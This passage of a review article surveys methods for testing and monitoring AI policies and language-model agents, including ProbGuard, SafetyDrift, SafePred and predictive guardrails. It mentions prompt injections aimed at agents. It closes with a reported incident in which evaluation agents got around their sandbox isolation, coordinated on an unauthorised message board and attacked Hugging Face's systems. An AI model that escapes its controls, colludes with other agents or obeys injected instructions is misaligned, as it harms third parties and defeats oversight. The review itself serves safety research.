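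They also tested policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, using a 25,517-state model of a drone flying between buildings in wind. A policy had to give the drone at least a 95% chance of staying safe from each state. In the three lightest winds, the policies met this standard in every state where any policy could. In the second-strongest and strongest winds, they fell short in 15 and 775 states, respectively, where a better policy would have met it.

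Like the guarantees of safety filters that use a model checker, this proof holds only if the real system behaves like the model.

For larger models, the researchers group similar states and test a fifth of each group. The whole group counts as unsafe if any test fails and as safe otherwise. On the video game *Skiing*, with about 2.2 million states, this cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five. But the result is no longer a proof, because the untested states in a group may behave differently. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe and the algorithm tests five at random, it has an 80% chance of missing the unsafe state.

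### Does looking for novelty find more failures?

When engineers can't list the states, they often use coverage, a measure of how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. A well-known example is MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is a fuzzer, a program that makes small random changes to test inputs. It starts with a pool of random starting states, changes one slightly and runs the policy from the result. MDPFuzz adds the new state to the pool if the policy doesn't fail but either earns a lower reward than it did from the original state or goes through a sequence of states unlike those seen so far. Pang and colleagues reported that the fuzzer found more failures when it searched for new sequences than when it didn't.

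Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In a task where several agents navigate together, the program overwrote the starting states in its pool, so it changed final states, in which the run was already over. In a walking task, about 20% of the changes left the input as it was. The version without novelty guidance existed for only one of the four tasks, and it still spent time calculating novelty. After the researchers corrected the errors and added the missing versions, the version without novelty guidance found more failures than the full version on three of the four tasks.

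They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, running 5,000 tests each. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks and about the same number on the seventh, which was landing a simulated spacecraft. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 33% more in a driving simulator and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Calculating novelty more than doubled the running time on every task except driving. They tried 20 other combinations of settings, and none justified the extra running time.

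Errors like these are easier to miss when each testing method comes with its own code for each simulator. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) write that no mature tool yet supports the different kinds of test. They offer an open-source tool that works with several common simulators, so engineers can run different methods on the same policy.

The replication undermines the claim that testing finds more failures when it seeks unfamiliar behaviour, at least for this measure of novelty. It also weakens the case for calling a policy safe because its tests had high coverage, since tests can visit many new states without going near the dangerous ones. Importance-driven testing avoids this problem by measuring what a decision could change, but it needs a model of the whole system.

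Counting failures can overstate how much a fuzzer has found, because hundreds of them may be variations on the same one. In two of the seven tasks, random testing seemed to find a wider range of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few types. Failures were also common even in the spacecraft task, which was the hardest of the seven for the testing methods. Its policy failed in about 0.5% of cases, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. If a policy failed once in a million runs, the same number of tests would most likely find none, and the fuzzers would have no known failure to start from.

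## Risk prediction for language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text. Developers often train one further by reinforcement learning and connect it to software tools, so that its text can open files, run programs or send email. The resulting agent's state includes the conversation so far and every file, account and web page within its reach. A few numbers can't describe all this, so a tester can't vary it as they could vary the wind around a drone or the traffic around a car. An action can be any command that someone could type, so a filter can't check a fixed list of actions as it could in a video game.

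Harm may also build up over steps that each look harmless. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give the example of an agent that leaks data by reading a confidential file, summarizing it and emailing the summary to someone outside the company.

A software agent's action can usually be stopped immediately. For example, blocking an email that would leak data prevents the leak, so a filter that recognises this last step doesn't have to predict the leak any earlier. Earlier warnings matter when a person needs time to review the case, or when a process continues after the agent starts it, such as a stove heating up.

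*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict such harm. Its 1,000 written action sequences come in pairs that carry out the same task, but one sequence in each pair serves a hidden unethical goal, such as rigging university admissions in favour of certain applicants. The model is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the sequence ends. People had an average F1 score of 0.907, after the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3. Three guardrail models, trained specifically to detect harmful content, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Half of the sequences end unethically, so answering "unethical" every time would score 0.667. Gemma3-27B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.839. Training on open misconduct seems to prepare models poorly for recognising its early stages.

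### Reducing the agent's world to true-or-false facts

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a paper they revised in 2026, avoid judging text altogether. Their monitor describes each state with a handful of predicates, which are facts that are either true or false. It works in four steps:

1. Experts define the unsafe state and choose the predicates. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than the limit.
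2. The agent performs the task many times, and ProbGuard counts how often each combination of facts follows another. In one example, 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off ended with it on, a probability of 16.85%.
3. In the household tasks, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. If four next states are possible and one never occurred in 184 steps, its probability becomes 1/188, or about 0.5%.
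4. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from the current combination. If this is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions, naming the rule at risk, the current state and the dangerous transition.

The result is a Markov chain, like the one for the machine that could be normal, drifting or failed. Some rules have a deadline. For example, a car at a green light with a clear road must move within 10 s. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and treats an expired countdown as a violation.

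Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested the monitor on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They used seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and learned each chain from 30 runs. They also measured false alarms on safe runs from six other kinds of traffic situation. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter:

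| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest average warning in any scenario | 15.84 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Median scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 15.84 s |
| Shortest | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.77 s |
| False-alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The 15.84 s warning without false alarms is the best of seven results. In three scenarios, the monitor gave less than a second of warning at that threshold. The 38.66 s warning is of little use, because the threshold that produced it also raised an alarm in every safe run.

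Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared these times with those of REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. With REDriver at its most cautious setting and ProbGuard at θ = 0.3, REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. They don't give REDriver's false-alarm rate, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

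The household test did involve a language model. An agent based on GPT-4o mini carried out tasks in a simulated home from SafeAgentBench, a collection of safety tests, again with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
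| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Adding a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the completed tasks. The warning is the more impressive result because it beat stopping at θ = 0.5 on both safety and completion.

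It's less clear how much of that benefit came from the forecast. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not compare ProbGuard with a general reminder to the agent to be careful. They name AgentSpec, a monitor that enforces written rules, as the leading alternative, but don't report its unsafe rate. They report only that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) than AgentSpec.

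Thirty runs is also a small sample. If 5% of runs end in a particular accident, there is a 21% chance that 30 runs include none. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests. The household tests would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a guarantee that also covers transitions missing from the data. They describe their models as useful in practice rather than certified.

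### Tracking what the agent has already touched

Dhodapkar and Pishori chose facts meant to apply to any office task. Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels, from none to credentials), the most powerful tool it has used (four levels, from reading files to using the network) and how reversible its actions are (three levels). This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. The data and tool levels never go down, because later actions don't change what the agent has already accessed or used.

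Twelve rules then assign each state one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a state counts as violated if the agent uses the network irreversibly after reading sensitive data. The violated level is absorbing, so a run that reaches it stays there. The forecast comes from a Markov chain over these five levels, and the 60 states are used only to classify the run.

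Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, ten in each of four categories, with 5 to 10 runs per task. They used 285 of the 357 runs to estimate the chain and the other 72 to test the monitor. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of a violation within a few steps exceeds a threshold.

In the chain for all tasks together, the chance of a violation within five steps was oddly higher from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%). Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the mild level occurred disproportionately often in communication tasks, where every run led to a violation. They therefore built a separate chain for each task category. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated. In data handling it was between 56% and 67%, and in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from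 every level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also find that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever without supervision. As in the example of the machine, this follows from how they built the chain, which has no level for a finished task. They note that real agents finish and stop, so they forecast over a limited number of steps.

On the 72 test runs, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. It was far ahead of a keyword search and of Claude Haiku, a smaller language model that judged each action separately:

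| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flag every communication and data-handling run | 96.8% | 11.7% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts for all 357 runs and was not tested as a monitor. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs and 6 of the other 157. A rule that used only the task category, flagging every communication and data-handling run, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs. SafetyDrift receives the category as an input, and the descriptions of the other monitors don't mention it. So the comparison doesn't show that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing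 the task category. The data was split into training and test sets by run, so the test runs were almost certainly repeats of tasks the chain had learned from.

### Asking a language model what happens next

Predicates and risk levels must be defined before the agent starts. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the world model to protect agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one example, an agent that has to get a Python program running changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The program then works, but other software that relied on the old version breaks.

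Before each action, the predictor receives a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such long simulations unreliable. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. In one case, the predictor warned that the agent would type a placeholder password to run a script. The agent then stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

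Chen and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor, on two sets of tasks. WASP contains prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, such as a web page. OS-Harm includes prompt injections and tasks in which the agent might cause harm through its own mistakes. HarmonyGuard, the strongest of the other guardrails overall, checks the agent's present output against the policies without predicting consequences:

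| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: complied with policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP: complied with policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |
| Tokens per task (OS-Harm) | 133,000 | 159,000 | 248,000 |

With SafePred, the agent became both safer and more successful, but it used nearly twice as many tokens and took about three times as long to run. SafePred's main purpose is to catch delayed harm, and there is little evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk. With no guardrail, the agent already complied with the policies in 41 of them (93.2%), so SafePred's perfect score reflects an improvement on only three tasks. A general safety prompt also brought compliance to 100%, although the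 agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, which is its rate for OS-Harm as a whole. The paper's other totals imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the unprotected agent.

Prediction also did little to improve accuracy in judging single actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labelled 90.6% of actions correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. This suggests much of the improvement came from how the agent used the feedback.

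Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined this step with newer models. They compared agents that had no prediction, agents that could consult one and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on one. Safety scores on office-style digital tasks rose for all four models with the compulsory check:

| Agent | Digital safety score, no prediction → check | Digital task completion | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
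|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one of the four. The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Optional predictions helped less. On the digital tasks, agents that consulted one changed their action about nine times in ten, but the rate of safety improvements was between 0% and 20%.

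Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. As with other rare failures, overall accuracy could be fairly high while the predictor missed many risky cases. The forecasts were worse at longer horizons, where a predictive guardrail is supposed to have its advantage.

Then they corrupted the content of the predictions in five ways before the agent saw them, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains. The same could be true of ProbGuard's warnings, so it would be valuable to compare them with a general reminder.

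### Facts that the summary leaves out

A monitor that reduces a run to a few facts gives the same forecast for any two runs that share those facts. SafetyDrift records that an agent sent an email after reading customer records, but not what the email contained. It therefore counts a violation whether the agent removed every name from its summary before sending it or attached the whole database. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to send something, so the monitor may partly be predicting that the agent will complete its task.

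The Markov chain also assumes that the future depends only on the present combination of facts, not on how the agent reached it. Suppose an agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. In half of the recorded runs it left to fetch an ingredient, and 95% of those runs stayed safe. In the other half it left to answer the door, and only 45% stayed safe. The chain averages the two and gives both kinds of run a 70% chance of staying safe. With a threshold of 60%, the monitor raises no alarm in either case, although it should when the agent has gone to answer the door.

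Dhodapkar and Pishori checked this assumption on their own data. Predictions of the next risk level were right 75.3% of the time using only the present level, 81.6% with the previous level added, and 83.6% with the one before that, so the history did matter. Yet a monitor that also used the previous level detected the same share of violations as one that used only the present level, with the same false-alarm rate. Their counts suggest that the type of task decides most outcomes, which would leave little for extra memory to improve.

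Engineers can add a predicate for each missing fact, but each one doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to learn from 30 runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that instead learns a compact memory of the whole run, updated as the run proceeds, and takes about 25 ms per call.

### When the predictor makes the agent's mistake

Using one language model to check another works best if their errors are independent. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 10 of 100 tasks, and the predictor that checks its actions misses one harmful action in ten. If the errors are independent, one harmful action gets through on average. If both models misread the same situations, the predictor might miss six of the ten, even though it does well on harmful actions in general. The ensembles whose members all made the same wrong prediction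 about the slippery zone had the same weakness.

Some overlap seems likely because language models learn from much of the same text, and because in SafePred the predictor reads the same description of the screen as the agent, including any hostile instructions in it. Chen and colleagues found that the predictor's main failures came from these instructions, which it sometimes treated as ordinary warnings.

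In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same model as agent and predictor. They also paired a Qwen3.5-27B agent with predictors from two other model families, Gemini and DeepSeek. The compulsory check still improved safety, but the agent completed fewer tasks, and optional predictions still lowered the safety score. Measuring the blind spots that agent and predictor share would require counting how often both are wrong about the same action.

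### Agents unlike those in the tests

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during use, so a household chain learned from GPT-4o mini would still reflect that model's behavior after engineers replaced the model. A more capable agent might turn off the stove more reliably, and the monitor would then raise needless alarms. The new agent might also take on longer jobs and follow sequences of actions that never occurred in the recordings.

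Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku and found similar violation rates, which they take as a sign that the task matters more than the model. They had only 19 such runs, and Haiku is the smaller of the two models, so the result is weak evidence about stronger agents. Zhao and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6-Terra are more relevant. The compulsory check raised the model's safety score on digital tasks by 5.8 points, but in household tasks the share of failed actions rose from 6.1% to 12.7%.

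An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can reach states far outside those a test's designers had in mind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the research organisation METR, found that the agents had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The evaluation placed the agents in separate sandboxes, so its design did not provide for hundreds of them working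 together on another company's systems. The investigators did not assess how effective safeguards were, and the incident is not evidence that any of these predictors would have given a warning.
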